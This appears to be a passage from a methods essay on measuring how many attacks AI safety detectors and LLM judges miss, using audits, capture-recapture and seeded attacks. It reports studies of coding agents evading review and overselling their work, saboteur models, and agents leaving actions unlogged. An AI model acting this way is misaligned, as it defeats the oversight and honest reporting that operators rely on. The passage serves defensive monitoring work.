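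People can catch a lot by reading only the transcripts that the judge scores highest for concerning behavior. When Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on three saboteur models, the automated auditor identified only one. The evidence against the other two came from a person who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts.

The same design can produce a lower bound on how common a behavior is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the research organization Transluce of 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. One AI judge looked for agents that weakened a review process without permission or oversold their work. A second model then argued against each case the judge called severe, and could overturn it. In the public dataset SWE-chat, the study found severe evasion of review in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788.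 In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

The study's main checks were designed to avoid false positives. The second model could remove severe cases but never add any, and the judge was instructed to treat unclear evidence of severity as not severe. The team also compared the results with a small hand-labeled set. But at a rate of 2%, 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases, too few to measure how many the judge misses. If the judge catches half of the severe cases, the true rate of severe evasion in SWE-chat is closer to 4%.

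A random audit would be practical here because the behavior is fairly common. If people read 300 of the sessions that the judge had cleared and found no severe evasion, at most about 49 cases would remain among all the cleared sessions. The judge found about 95, so its recall would be at least 0.66. This estimate assumes that people can recognize the cases, and Zhang notes that omissions, such as never starting a required code review, are hard to spot because finding them requires checking the whole transcript.

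Prediction-powered inference uses people to correct the judge's count instead of checking each report. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2023 article in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues as its source. The judge labels all N requests, people label a random n of them, and the estimate is

judge's count + (N / n) × (people's count in the sample − judge's count in the sample).

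This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the human sample is random, but it can be very imprecise. A human sample of 10,000 contains about ten of the judge's false alarms, and each one subtracts about 1,000 from the estimate. The number of false alarms varies by about three from sample to sample, so the estimate varies by more than 3,000.

In this basic form, the method beats a human-only audit only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than there are missed attacks. In this example, the judge makes about 10,000 mistakes and there are 200 missed attacks. PPI++, a later version, gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable, but its variance here would be only about 1% lower than that of a human-only audit.

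The table compares these designs for the running example, assuming that human reviewers make no mistakes. All of the estimates average 200.

| Audit | Human reviews | Standard deviation of estimated missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | 447 |
| Half near the threshold, half elsewhere | 10,000 | 317 |
| Best possible split between those groups | 10,000 | 250 |
| Judge's count, corrected by a random human sample | 10,000 | about 3,170 |
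| Everything the judge reports, plus 10,000 random requests that it cleared | 20,159 | 200 |

The judge is much more useful for deciding what people should read than as a source of counts.

### When the judge misses the same attacks

A judge that reads the same text as the detector may miss the same attacks. In the running example, 162 of the 200 missed attacks use the novel method. If the judge, like the detector, catches 95% of familiar attacks and 35% of novel ones, it would find only about 93 of the 200.

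The operator might have measured the judge's sensitivity on the benchmark with 95% familiar attacks, where the judge would score 0.92. Dividing 93 by 0.92 gives 101 missed attacks and a recall of 0.89. This calculation assumes that attacks the detector missed are no harder for the judge than other attacks of the same kind. If missed attacks are harder, the recall estimate will be even more inflated.

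Zhang and colleagues found that their judge mostly missed defects that required comparing several turns, such as an agent losing track of what the customer was confirming, but was better at catching defects visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. A similar judge run as a second check would probably miss many of the same defects.

A reviewer with different information has a better chance. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) study detectors that are safety classifiers, which label exchanges with a language model as safe or unsafe. They trained small statistical models, called probes, to predict from a classifier's internal activations whether its verdict was wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and another "unsafe" ones, and the system reverses any verdict that the probe predicts is more likely wrong than right.

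Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. Probes given only the classifier's score caught 10 to 48 percentage points less in every combination. Sandoval and Topcu explain that missed items often have confident "safe" scores, which show little sign of the error. An operator could use the stronger probes to choose strata, which would move some of the confident misses into a group small enough to review heavily.

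The probes still failed to catch 19% to 71% of the missed items. Sandoval and Topcu could measure this because another language model had labeled every item in the datasets, and they treated those labels as correct. An unsafe item that this model also labeled safe would not count as a miss. They repeated the scoring with the datasets' human labels and got similar or slightly higher catch rates. Live traffic has neither set of labels. The method also requires access to the classifier's internals, which an operator who rents a classifier through an online interface usually doesn't have.

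### People miss rare targets

Experiments on visual search suggest that human reviewers recognize a smaller share of attacks when attacks are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools on screens cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the screens did.

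Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists who read mammograms. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the cases were positive, but 30% when the same cases were mixed into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare.

These experiments used images, and the effect on people who read logs could be larger or smaller. But reviewers in a random audit would see one attack per 50,000 requests, making attacks far rarer than the targets in either experiment. If reviewers miss 30% of the attacks they read, an audit of 10,000 requests that finds no attacks puts the upper limit at about 4,300 missed attacks, up from about 3,000.

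Tests of human reviewers often make targets much more common than they are in practice. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave machine learning researchers an AI-written audit report and about 90 minutes per case, and told them that half the cases contained sabotage. A reviewer who expects sabotage in half the cases will probably look harder than one who has read thousands of harmless logs. The hit rate from such a test may therefore overstate how much reviewers catch in routine audits.

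Targeted audits help with this because attacks make up a larger share of the requests that reviewers see. Attacks are 0.3% of the requests near the threshold and 1.6% of those the judge reports. The operator can also add known attacks to the reviewers' queue to measure how many they miss.

### Filling in the missing labels

Instead of reviewing any unflagged requests, an operator might try having a model predict their labels. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) give each unlabeled item a probability of being positive. They draw a random set of labels from those probabilities and calculate recall, then repeat both steps many times to get a range of plausible values. They developed the method because the best and worst cases, in which the classifier is right or wrong about every unlabeled item, were too far apart to be useful.

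In their experiments, the method gave generally accurate results with up to 30% of the labels missing, even when a label's value affected its chance of being missing. In the running example, 99.99% of the labels are missing, and all the known ones belong to flagged requests.

The range of results can also be far too narrow, because it reflects chance in the draws but not possible errors in the predicted probabilities. If those probabilities average 0.01% instead of the true 0.002%, the method fills in about 1,000 missed attacks instead of 200. Random variation between draws is only about 32 attacks, so the method would give a recall between 0.43 and 0.46, when the true value is 0.8.

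Probes can give a similar estimate. If a probe's probabilities are correct on average, their mean over all the items a classifier passed equals the share of those items that are unsafe. Sandoval and Topcu prove this, and note that it may not hold when the traffic changes. On their test data, the probes' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on average. The gap might be smaller on traffic that is almost entirely harmless, but a consistent error of 1.1 points would add about 110,000 missed attacks to the estimate in the running example.

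Sandoval and Topcu also use the probes to decide when to collect new labels. They gradually added a new type of harmful content to recorded traffic and set an alarm to go off when the probes flagged possible errors more often than usual. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, but in the median run the new type already made up 11.5% of the traffic by then, compared with 0.01% for all attacks combined in the running example.

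In another experiment, they introduced several types of content one after another and updated the system after each alarm. Two of the five sequences ended when a new type set off no alarm. The system collects labels only after an alarm, so it gathered none to show whether the new content was getting through.

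## Capture-recapture: estimating the missed from the overlap between detectors

Audits take a lot of work because reviewers have to search through many harmless requests. An operator with a second way of finding attacks, such as another monitor, user reports or alerts from decoy credentials, can instead estimate how many were missed from the overlap between the two sets of finds. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wildlife. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then check how many in a later catch are marked.

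Suppose a second channel finds 500 attacks in the running example, and the detector also flagged 400 of them.

| | Found by second channel | Not found by second channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Unflagged | 100 | ? | ? |
| Total | 500 | ? | ? |

The detector flagged 80% of the second channel's attacks. If it flagged 80% of all the others too, its 800 catches are 80% of 1,000 attacks. The known attacks add up to 900, so the empty cell must be 100. Call the sizes of the two lists n₁ and n₂, and the overlap m. Then

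total attacks = n₁ × n₂ / m, and the detector's recall = m / n₂.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it is undefined when there is no overlap. Chapman's correction, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses to count infections from two databases, fixes both problems:

total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

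In the running example, this gives an estimate of 999.75 attacks, with the usual 95% interval running from 969 to 1,031, which puts recall between 0.78 and 0.83. For a five-point margin on recall, the second channel would need to find only about 250 attacks, while a random audit would take about 1.6 million reviews.

The correction matters more when the lists are short. *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, a blog post by a Microsoft data scientist, applies the method to software bugs. In its example, a company's engineers find 40 bugs, outside researchers find 20, and 4 bugs are on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 20 / 4 = 200 bugs, and Chapman's version gives 171. If only 3 bugs were on both lists, the estimates would be 267 and 214.

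The post gives a total of 100 because it treats 4 / 20 as the outsiders' detection rate. Each group's rate is measured against the other group's list, so 4 / 20 is the engineers' rate: they had found 4 of the outsiders' 20 bugs. The outsiders found 4 of the engineers' 40 bugs, or 10%, so their 20 finds imply a total of 200.

### What the estimate assumes

The interval accounts only for chance. The estimate also depends on assumptions that *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* and other epidemiological studies state in similar terms:

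- Closed population: both channels had the same set of attacks to find.
- Exact matching: the operator can tell when two records describe the same attack.
- No false entries: everything on either list is a real attack.
- Equal catchability: a channel is equally likely to find any of the attacks.
- Independence: an attack that one channel finds is no more or less likely to turn up in the other.

The assumption that all attacks are equally catchable is stricter than necessary. If the second channel finds all kinds of attacks equally well, the attacks it finds are representative of all attacks, and it doesn't matter if the detector finds some kinds more easily than others. The estimate goes wrong when both channels find the same kinds more easily.

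The table shows what happens in the running example when other things go wrong. The true recall is 0.8 in every row.

| What happens | Second channel's list | Overlap | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 500 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| The operator fails to match 40 shared attacks | 500 | 360 | 1,111 | 0.72 |
| The second list includes 100 harmless requests | 600 | 400 | 1,200 | 0.67 |
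| Staff pass 200 of the detector's catches to the second channel, which would have missed them | 700 | 600 | 933 | 0.86 |
| Both channels miss the same attacks | 500 | 475 | 842 | 0.95 |

False entries on the detector's list also inflate the estimate. If the operator used all 1,000 flags instead of the 800 confirmed attacks, the estimate would be 1,250, the true total divided by the detector's precision of 0.8. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on a formal mathematics project, derives the same relationship for the case where the other list is complete.

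That paper also describes an earlier experiment in which the researchers extracted citations by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, which implied that the researchers had found 27–35% of all the citations. Two problems pushed this estimate down. An author who cites something by label has no need to cite it by name too, so the overlap was likely to be small even if the extraction missed very little. Name matching also produced false links. The experiment had no true count, so the researchers could not measure the error.

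Sometimes matching is impossible, for instance because each channel reports only how many attacks it found per customer. Gadrich and Katriel propose an alternative for this situation in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017). Two inspectors count the defects in each of many items, and the estimate uses the covariance of their counts, a measure of how far the two counts rise and fall together:

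average defects per item = (first inspector's average × second inspector's average) / covariance.

In a simulation where items averaged ten defects and the two inspectors caught 40% and 70% of them, estimates from 100 items averaged 10.51 defects per item, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The formula assumes that defects occur independently at a constant rate. Attacks often come in campaigns, which would raise both channels' counts together and make the estimate too low. If the variance of the attack count were ten times its mean, the formula would return a tenth of the true figure.

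A detector that blocks attacks breaks the closed-population assumption if the flagged requests never reach the second channel. The second channel might then find 100 of the 200 missed attacks, with no overlap, and Chapman's formula would estimate 80,900 attacks. The operator can avoid this by running the second channel on a copy of all the traffic, including the blocked requests.

### Shared blind spots

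Dependence between the channels is harder to fix. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives a typical cause. Hospital doctors' diagnoses determine which cases enter the national hospital database, and the same doctors are often responsible for reporting those cases to the other sources. A case in one source is therefore more likely to appear in another, which makes the estimated total too low. Two monitors that read the same text or learned from the same past attacks are likely to have the same problem.

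In the running example, 750 attacks are familiar and 250 are novel. Suppose the second channel finds 500 of the familiar attacks and none of the novel ones. The detector flags 95% of familiar attacks, so the two lists overlap on about 475. The estimated total is therefore 800 × 500 / 475 = 842 attacks, and recall appears to be 0.95.

The full table, which the operator can't see, would be:

| | Found by second channel | Not found by second channel |
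|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 325 |
| Unflagged | 25 | 175 |

Statisticians measure dependence with the odds ratio. Among the flagged attacks, the odds that the second channel found one are 475 to 325, or about 1.46. Among the unflagged attacks they are 25 to 175, or about 0.14. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of about 10. Independent channels have an odds ratio of 1. In general,

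odds ratio = (found by both × found by neither) / (found only by the detector × found only by the second channel).

The operator knows every number in this formula except the number found by neither. Rearranging it gives

found by neither = odds ratio × 325 × 25 / 475 = odds ratio × 17.1.

An odds ratio of 1 implies 17 unseen attacks, and an odds ratio of 10.2 implies 175. Both fit the three known counts perfectly, as does any other odds ratio, so the two lists contain no evidence about whether they are independent.

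The error can't be seen from the confidence interval either, which runs from 831 to 853 and is about a third as wide as in the independent case. The large overlap makes the estimate look more precise even though it is 158 attacks too low.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) emphasizes that every capture-recapture estimate needs an untestable assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones. Models with different assumptions can fit the same data equally well and give arbitrarily different totals, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. The paper recommends not producing an estimate if nobody can justify an assumption for the dataset.

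### Estimating each kind of attack separately

If the operator knows which characteristics make some attacks harder to find, one remedy is to group attacks by those characteristics and estimate the number missed in each group. *drpop* (2021) describes a software package for this purpose. The method assumes that the lists are independent among cases with the same recorded characteristics, but not necessarily across all cases.

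Suppose the detector flags 712 familiar attacks and 88 novel ones, and the second channel finds 450 familiar and 50 novel, of which the detector also flagged 427 and 18. Combining the groups gives an estimate of 800 × 500 / 445, or 899 attacks. Estimating each group separately gives 712 × 450 / 427 = 750 familiar attacks and 88 × 50 / 18 = 244 novel ones, for a total of about 995, which is close to the true 1,000.

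The operator needs to classify only the attacks that at least one channel found. But the second channel has to find some attacks of every kind. If it finds no novel attacks, the formula for that group becomes 88 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. An undefined result is still better than the combined estimate of 842, because it shows the operator which attacks the second channel provides no information about. If both channels miss every attack of some kind, that kind won't have a group.

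### Adding a third list

A third channel can provide evidence about the dependence between the other two. Suppose it finds a random fifth of all 1,000 attacks in the last table. Of its 200 finds, 95 are on both of the other lists, 65 only on the detector's, 5 only on the second channel's and 35 on neither. All four numbers are known, so the operator can calculate the odds ratio among these attacks:

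95 × 35 / (65 × 5) = 10.2.

The other two channels found 660 attacks that the third missed: 380 are on both lists, 260 only on the detector's and 20 only on the second channel's. If the odds ratio is the same among these attacks, the number that no channel found is 10.2 × 260 × 20 / 380, or 140. Adding the 860 known attacks gives the correct total of 1,000.

Log-linear models generalize this calculation. They express the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum of terms, with one term for each list and one for each pair of lists that may depend on each other. Three lists give seven known counts, just enough to estimate a constant, three list terms and three pair terms. The counts can't also estimate a three-way term, so the model sets it to zero, which assumes that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same whether or not the third list contains the attack.

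That assumption fails if all three channels share a blind spot. Suppose the third channel finds a fifth of the familiar attacks and none of the novel ones. The three lists then contain 828 different attacks, and the same calculation estimates that all three channels missed only 18 more. The estimated total is 846 and the estimated recall is still 0.95, even though the model allows for dependence between every pair of lists.

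The operator can get some warning in this case by comparing pairs of lists. The second and third channels find 500 and 150 attacks, with 100 in common, which implies a total of 750. That can't be right, because the operator already knows of 828. The French study of HIV diagnoses used a similar comparison to look for dependence before fitting its models. But finding a problem this way doesn't show how many attacks are missing.

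Passing cases between channels can also violate the assumption. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman et al., 2014) shows that standard log-linear models can be seriously biased when one source refers people directly to another. The same thing happens when analysts investigate a user because of a detector alert and then add their findings to a supposedly separate list. The operator should record where each find came from, so that these referrals don't count as independent discoveries.

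An operator could include a term for referrals, but there may not be enough data to estimate it. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, which studied whooping cough and pneumococcal disease, found that some of the more realistic models experts suggested had too many parameters to estimate. Dropping terms makes a model easier to estimate, but choosing the version that best fits the known counts doesn't test the assumption about the unknown count. Even so, most of the estimators in that study were less biased than a count of all known cases.

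### Reporting a range instead of one number

When the operator can't justify assuming that the detectors are independent, a range of odds ratios may be easier to defend. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) develops this approach and uses it to estimate how many people in Brussels inject drugs. The operator states the smallest and largest plausible odds ratios, and the method returns every total consistent with that range, allowing for sampling error.

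The table shows the largest total and lowest recall for different limits in the running example, without the allowance for sampling error.

| Largest odds ratio allowed | Total if overlap is 400 | Recall | Total if overlap is 475 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 842 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 0.73 | 859 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 0.57 | 911 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 0.42 | 996 | 0.80 |
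| 20 | 2,900 | 0.28 | 1,167 | 0.69 |

With an overlap of 475, an operator who allows odds ratios from 1 to 5 would report a recall between 0.88 and 0.95, which excludes the true recall of 0.8. To include it, the operator would have to allow odds ratios up to slightly more than 10. If the operator assumes only that the dependence isn't negative, the ordinary estimate is an upper limit on recall.

For three lists, Sun and colleagues also limit the three-way term, which multiplies or divides the estimated number of unseen attacks by a chosen factor. In the example where all three channels miss the novel attacks, that factor would have to be nearly 10 for the range to include the true number. Three lists help only if the operator has reason to think at least one of them doesn't share the others' blind spots.

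Another option is the lower bound that the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1987 for searches in which some targets are harder to find than others. It uses only f₁, the number of attacks found exactly once, and f₂, the number found exactly twice:

unseen attacks ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂).

Suppose the number of times a series of similar searches finds an attack follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The chances of zero, one and two finds are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) / 2. Squaring the chance of one find and dividing by twice the chance of two gives e^(−λ), the chance of zero. If λ varies between attacks, this formula underestimates on average, so it gives a lower bound. With a fixed number of searches t, a more exact version multiplies the result by (t − 1) / t.

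This works only if the searches are about equally good. With the detector and second channel from the first table, f₁ is 500 and f₂ is 400. The two-search version gives an estimate of 156 unseen attacks, more than the actual 100, because the detector finds more attacks than the second channel does.

Repeated scans by the same AI model seem better suited to the formula. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Tal, Kloos and colleagues had five configurations of Claude models search ten small software projects for vulnerabilities, with five identical scans of each project. They compared the models' findings with those of Snyk's own code scanner. Of the 158 model findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 that didn't match, 80 appeared in only one scan and 24 in two. Some flaws are clearly much easier for a model to find than others.

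If all 161 unmatched reports were real, Chao's formula would imply at least 107 more that no scan found. But some were false, and false reports that appear only once inflate the estimate. Repetition doesn't prove that a report is true. In one project, all 25 model scans reported a database vulnerability in code that printed the query but never ran it.

The scans can also agree because they share a weakness. On the largest project, one configuration had the same score in all five scans and missed every path-traversal flaw on the scanner's list each time. These flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. A flaw that every scan misses adds nothing to f₁ or f₂, so it doesn't raise the estimate. If five scans report exactly the same findings, the estimate of unseen flaws is zero.

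### Phishing feeds and software bugs

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied capture-recapture to attacks on the live internet. It compared two major reports of phishing sites over 80 days and estimated that together they captured about 40% of scams (groups of phishing attempts with similar behavior) but about 80% of the netblocks involved (ranges of 256 neighboring internet addresses). The higher netblock figure makes sense because one netblock can host several scams, and a single reported scam is enough to identify it.

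Both figures came from the same data, so the choice of unit matters here as much as it does for requests and campaigns. Moore and Clayton explain in *How hard can it be to measure phishing?* (2010) that organized gangs were by then giving every email a unique link, which made counts of links meaningless. In other cases, hundreds of addresses led to the same page on one hacked machine. An operator who compares lists link by link could find almost no overlap between two channels that had detected the same campaign.

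Moore and Clayton also found that phishing sites missing from a company's list lasted much longer than those on it. Banks hired these companies to remove phishing sites, but the companies didn't share their lists with competitors. A site that targeted one of a company's client banks lasted 13 hours on average when the company knew about it and 112 hours when only a competitor did. Moore and Clayton hadn't recognized this effect in an earlier paper, which reported lifetimes that people in the industry thought were too long.

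Quick removal can also bias capture-recapture estimates. If one company takes down a site within hours, its competitor has less time to find it, so their lists overlap less. This would make phishing look more common and both companies' recall look worse. If both companies favored the same kinds of sites, the effect would be the opposite. The 2007 study acknowledged that reports might favor certain kinds of phishing, but it had no complete list of attacks to check its estimates against.

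Software engineers have used the method since 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as a capture. Inspectors can record defects in a common format, which makes matching easier, and work separately, which rules out referrals. They may still find the same obvious defects and miss the same subtle ones. Microsoft's guide to counting bugs recommends having at least three or four shared finds and treating the answer as accurate only to within about a factor of two. It warns that the overlap may be too high, because engineers look where attackers are focusing, or too low, because they check for known bugs before reporting their own.

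### Counting agent actions that no log recorded

Researchers have recently begun using capture-recapture with AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reviews some of this work. For example, VSAT, a preprint by Daishiro Hirashima, estimates how complete an AI security audit of a web application is. The audit examines the application from several perspectives, and each counts as a capture. Another project, by Parit Kansal, used language models as judges to count labeling errors. Its intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a raw count.

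Theodoro's own study counts actions missing from an AI agent's logs, not attacks. An action is a tool call that changes the agent's environment or sends data out. The study is still useful here because it tests the method against a known answer. In the experiments, a separate ledger recorded every action, and the estimators had no access to it.

The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions and kept three incomplete records. Two were telemetry logs, one from the programs sending the tool calls and one from the systems receiving them. The third was the final state of the environment, including outgoing messages. In the primary condition, Theodoro simultaneously shut down the relays carrying both telemetry logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Actions during the outage could disappear from both logs. The outage didn't affect the final state, but that record missed any action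 the agent later overwrote or undid.

The estimator combined the two telemetry logs into one list and used the final state as the second. It then applied the Lincoln-Petersen formula, with a wider interval than usual because an outage removes many records at once. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in none of the records. The median error of the estimate was 3.9 actions.

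Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 that failed integrity checks, mostly because some tool calls ran late. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the remaining 277 runs. This met the preregistered criterion, which required the lower confidence limit on that success rate to be at least 90%. If all 23 excluded runs are counted as failures, the success rate is 269 of 300, with a lower limit of 85.7%, which does not meet the criterion.

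The exclusions don't seem to have hidden many failures. Twenty of the excluded runs left complete records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them. Including those brings the total to 288 of 300. A bigger limitation is that the runs reused the same 216 sessions, so they provide less evidence than 277 independent runs would. They also came from a single test system.

The result depended on using the final state. When Theodoro used only the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had lost the same actions, so their large overlap made them look nearly complete.

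Adding the final state helped because it was about as likely to contain actions that both telemetry logs had lost as it was to contain other actions. According to the ledger, it contained 59.6% of the actions lost by both logs and 60.4% of the others across all 277 runs. The odds ratio that would have made each run's estimate exactly right had a median of 1.04, and half of the runs fell between 0.83 and 1.29. An operator couldn't check this without a complete ledger.

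Theodoro also tried allowing for some dependence. Intervals that assumed an odds ratio of exactly 1 contained the true count in 250 runs, and those that allowed any odds ratio from 1 to 1.5 contained it in 271. But Theodoro chose these limits after seeing the results. A limit of 1.5 would be far too low for the detectors with shared blind spots in the running example.

Four earlier experiments started with complete logs and removed records by simulation. They show how the method fails without any clear sign in the results.

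| Simulated condition | Share of 95% intervals that contained the true count |
|---|---|
| Logs lose records one at a time, and exact IDs link them | 95% |
| Analysts match records by what the action did, in back-office tasks | 89% |
| The same matching method, in infrastructure tasks | 40% |
| A batch tool runs many actions, but the logs record a single call | 76% |
| Logs lose 12 consecutive actions together | 56% |
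| Logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state can't show | 19% |
| One record in 20 is forged in all three logs | 0% |

With the batch tool, the estimate of missing actions was still positive in 99.5% of cases, so a positive estimate didn't mean that the logs covered every route. The agent had run 86% of its actions through that tool, although Theodoro had predicted at most 30%.

The 19% result is especially relevant to security because someone trying to hide an attack would aim to remove the same actions from all the records. A slight tendency for actions to disappear in this way ruined the estimate but barely widened the intervals. The main experiment had no attacker, and the only adversarial test in the earlier experiments was a prompt asking the agent to make the method undercount its actions.

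Theodoro concludes that the method is reliable only under six conditions, which an operator has to check from the design of the system:

- No counter already numbers every action, since reading the counter would then be better.
- The operator can link records exactly.
- At least two logs record each action separately, whatever route it takes, and they don't lose whole batches at once.
- One of the records is of a different kind from the others.
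- Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest.
- The interval allows for losses in blocks.

For attack detection, a different kind of record might come from a channel that doesn't use the request text the detector reads. A second classifier reading the same text is more like the second telemetry log.

### Making one list a random sample

An operator can guarantee independence by drawing one of the lists at random. Whether a request enters a random sample has nothing to do with whether the detector flagged it. Ge, Zhang and colleagues use this design in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), where they call the random sample an "anchor stream". If both lists are accurate, the estimate is

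total = cases on the existing list + cases found only in the sample / share of the population sampled.

The formula is the same as for a random audit. Ge and colleagues extend it to existing lists that contain false entries. They estimate the list's precision from the sample and multiply the number of cases on the list by it.

The method was tested on a simulated population of 5,000 people, 500 of whom had a disease. High-risk people were overrepresented on the existing list, and only 72% of its entries were real cases. The other list was a random sample of 100 people, all diagnosed without error. The table shows the results over 2,000 simulations.

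| Estimate | Average total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman's formula, both lists | 696.8 | 229.3 |
| Random sample alone | 496.0 | 148.1 |
| Combined estimate, with the list's precision known | 499.2 | 104.1 |
| Combined estimate, with precision estimated from the sample | 501.1 | 122.7 |

False entries explain the error in Chapman's estimate, since 500 divided by 0.72 is about 694. Dependence doesn't explain it, because Chapman's formula used the same two lists as the combined estimates. With a larger sample of 1,000 people, the formula still averaged 698.8, and because the intervals were much narrower, only 0.5% of them contained the true total.

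Ge and colleagues also applied the design to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta, 83 of whom hospitals had reported as having a recurrence. Registry staff reviewed the records of a random 200 patients, including 17 of the 83. The review confirmed a recurrence in 14 of those 17, which implies about 68 real cases among the 83. It also found 17 recurrences that the hospitals hadn't reported, which scale up to about 88 across all the patients. The estimated total is 156, compared with 178 from Chapman's formula. By this estimate, the hospitals had reported only about 44% of the recurrences.

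The design works with any number of other channels, however dependent they are on each other. The operator combines the attacks they all find into one list and uses the random sample to estimate only how many attacks are missing from it. In the first version of the running example, the detector and the second channel together find 900 attacks, leaving 100 for the sample to estimate instead of 200. With 10,000 random reviews, this lowers the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed attacks from 447 to about 316.

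A random list removes the need to assume independence, but the sample still has to be large enough to find some of those 100 attacks. On average, 10,000 reviews would find only 0.1 of them.

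## Seeding known attacks into live traffic

When attacks are too rare for a random sample to find any, the operator can insert known attacks, called seeds, to see whether the detector catches them. The operator knows which requests are seeds, so nobody has to search for the ones the detector missed. In capture-recapture terms, the operator releases marked animals instead of catching wild ones to mark. Seeding removes the need for a second detection channel, but only if seeds are as easy to detect as real attacks.

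The idea comes from software testing. *Software Quality* credits it to Harlan Mills, who described it in a 1972 IBM report. One member of a test team deliberately inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. Suppose they find s of the S seeded faults and n original ones. If original faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, then

original faults = n × S / s, and faults remaining = n × (S − s) / s.

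Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, states explicitly that the seeded faults must be representative of the actual ones. In an exercise from the same Simon Fraser University course, testers find three times as many original faults as seeded ones. With 100 seeded faults, that ratio implies 300 original faults.

In the running example, the detector catches 800 real attacks. If it also catches 160 of 200 seeds, the formula gives 1,000 attacks in total and 200 missed, which is correct.

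### Planting seeds and taking them out

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write new attacks or collect old ones, and sort them by kind.
2. Insert them where customers' requests enter the system, at random times and from accounts that look ordinary, so that they pass through every stage of detection.
3. Keep the list of seeds away from the reviewers and from the people who tune the detector.
4. Count how many seeds the detector flags, and how many of those the reviewers confirm as attacks.
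5. Remove every seed before it can do harm, and delete it from the records.

A seeded attack that gets past the detector will reach whatever the detector protects, so the operator has to intercept it there or make it harmless in advance. Making it harmless can change whether the detector catches it, because the detector may react to the part the operator removed.

Seeds can also hide real attacks. At airports that insert false weapons into X-ray images, a screener who spots one has to inspect the bag again without the false image, in case the bag also contains a real weapon. In the running example, leaving 160 caught seeds in the records would raise the number of confirmed attacks from 800 to 960, and reviewers might suspend accounts that have no real user.

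### The estimate and its interval

Estimated recall is the share of seeds caught, s / S, with the usual 95% margin of error for a proportion. Catching 160 of 200 gives 0.80, plus or minus 0.055. Getting the margin down to five points takes about 250 seeds, while a random audit would take 1.6 million reviews. If the detector catches all 200, the rule of three gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 98.5% on recall.

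These margins account only for sampling error. Suppose true recall is 80%, but all 200 seeds are of the familiar kind and the detector catches 190 of them. Estimated recall is then 95%, with an interval from 91% to 97%. Adding more seeds of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

The operator therefore inserts another 200 seeds that use the novel method, and the detector catches 70 of them, or 35%. Weighting each rate by its share of real attacks gives

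recall = 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80.

The interval now runs from 0.77 to 0.83, but only if the operator knows that a quarter of the attacks are novel. Recall here equals 0.95 − 0.60 × the novel share. The seeds provide no information about that share, so without other evidence recall could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.95.

The attacks the detector caught are a skewed guide to the mix. Only 11% of them are novel, which would give a recall of 0.88. The operator can correct for this by dividing the 712 familiar and 88 novel catches by the recall on seeds of each kind:

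712 / 0.95 + 88 / 0.35 ≈ 749 + 251 = 1,000.

This recovers both the true mix and the true recall, but it depends heavily on the novel seeds. Their measured recall could fall anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.42 by chance, which would put the estimated number of novel attacks between about 210 and 314 and the estimated overall recall between 0.75 and 0.83.

The correction can't account for a kind of attack that the detector never catches, because there are no catches to scale up. If the service also received 250 attacks of a third kind that nobody had thought to seed, and the detector missed them all, true recall would be 800 / 1,250, or 0.64, but the calculation would still give 0.80.

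### Covert tests at US airports

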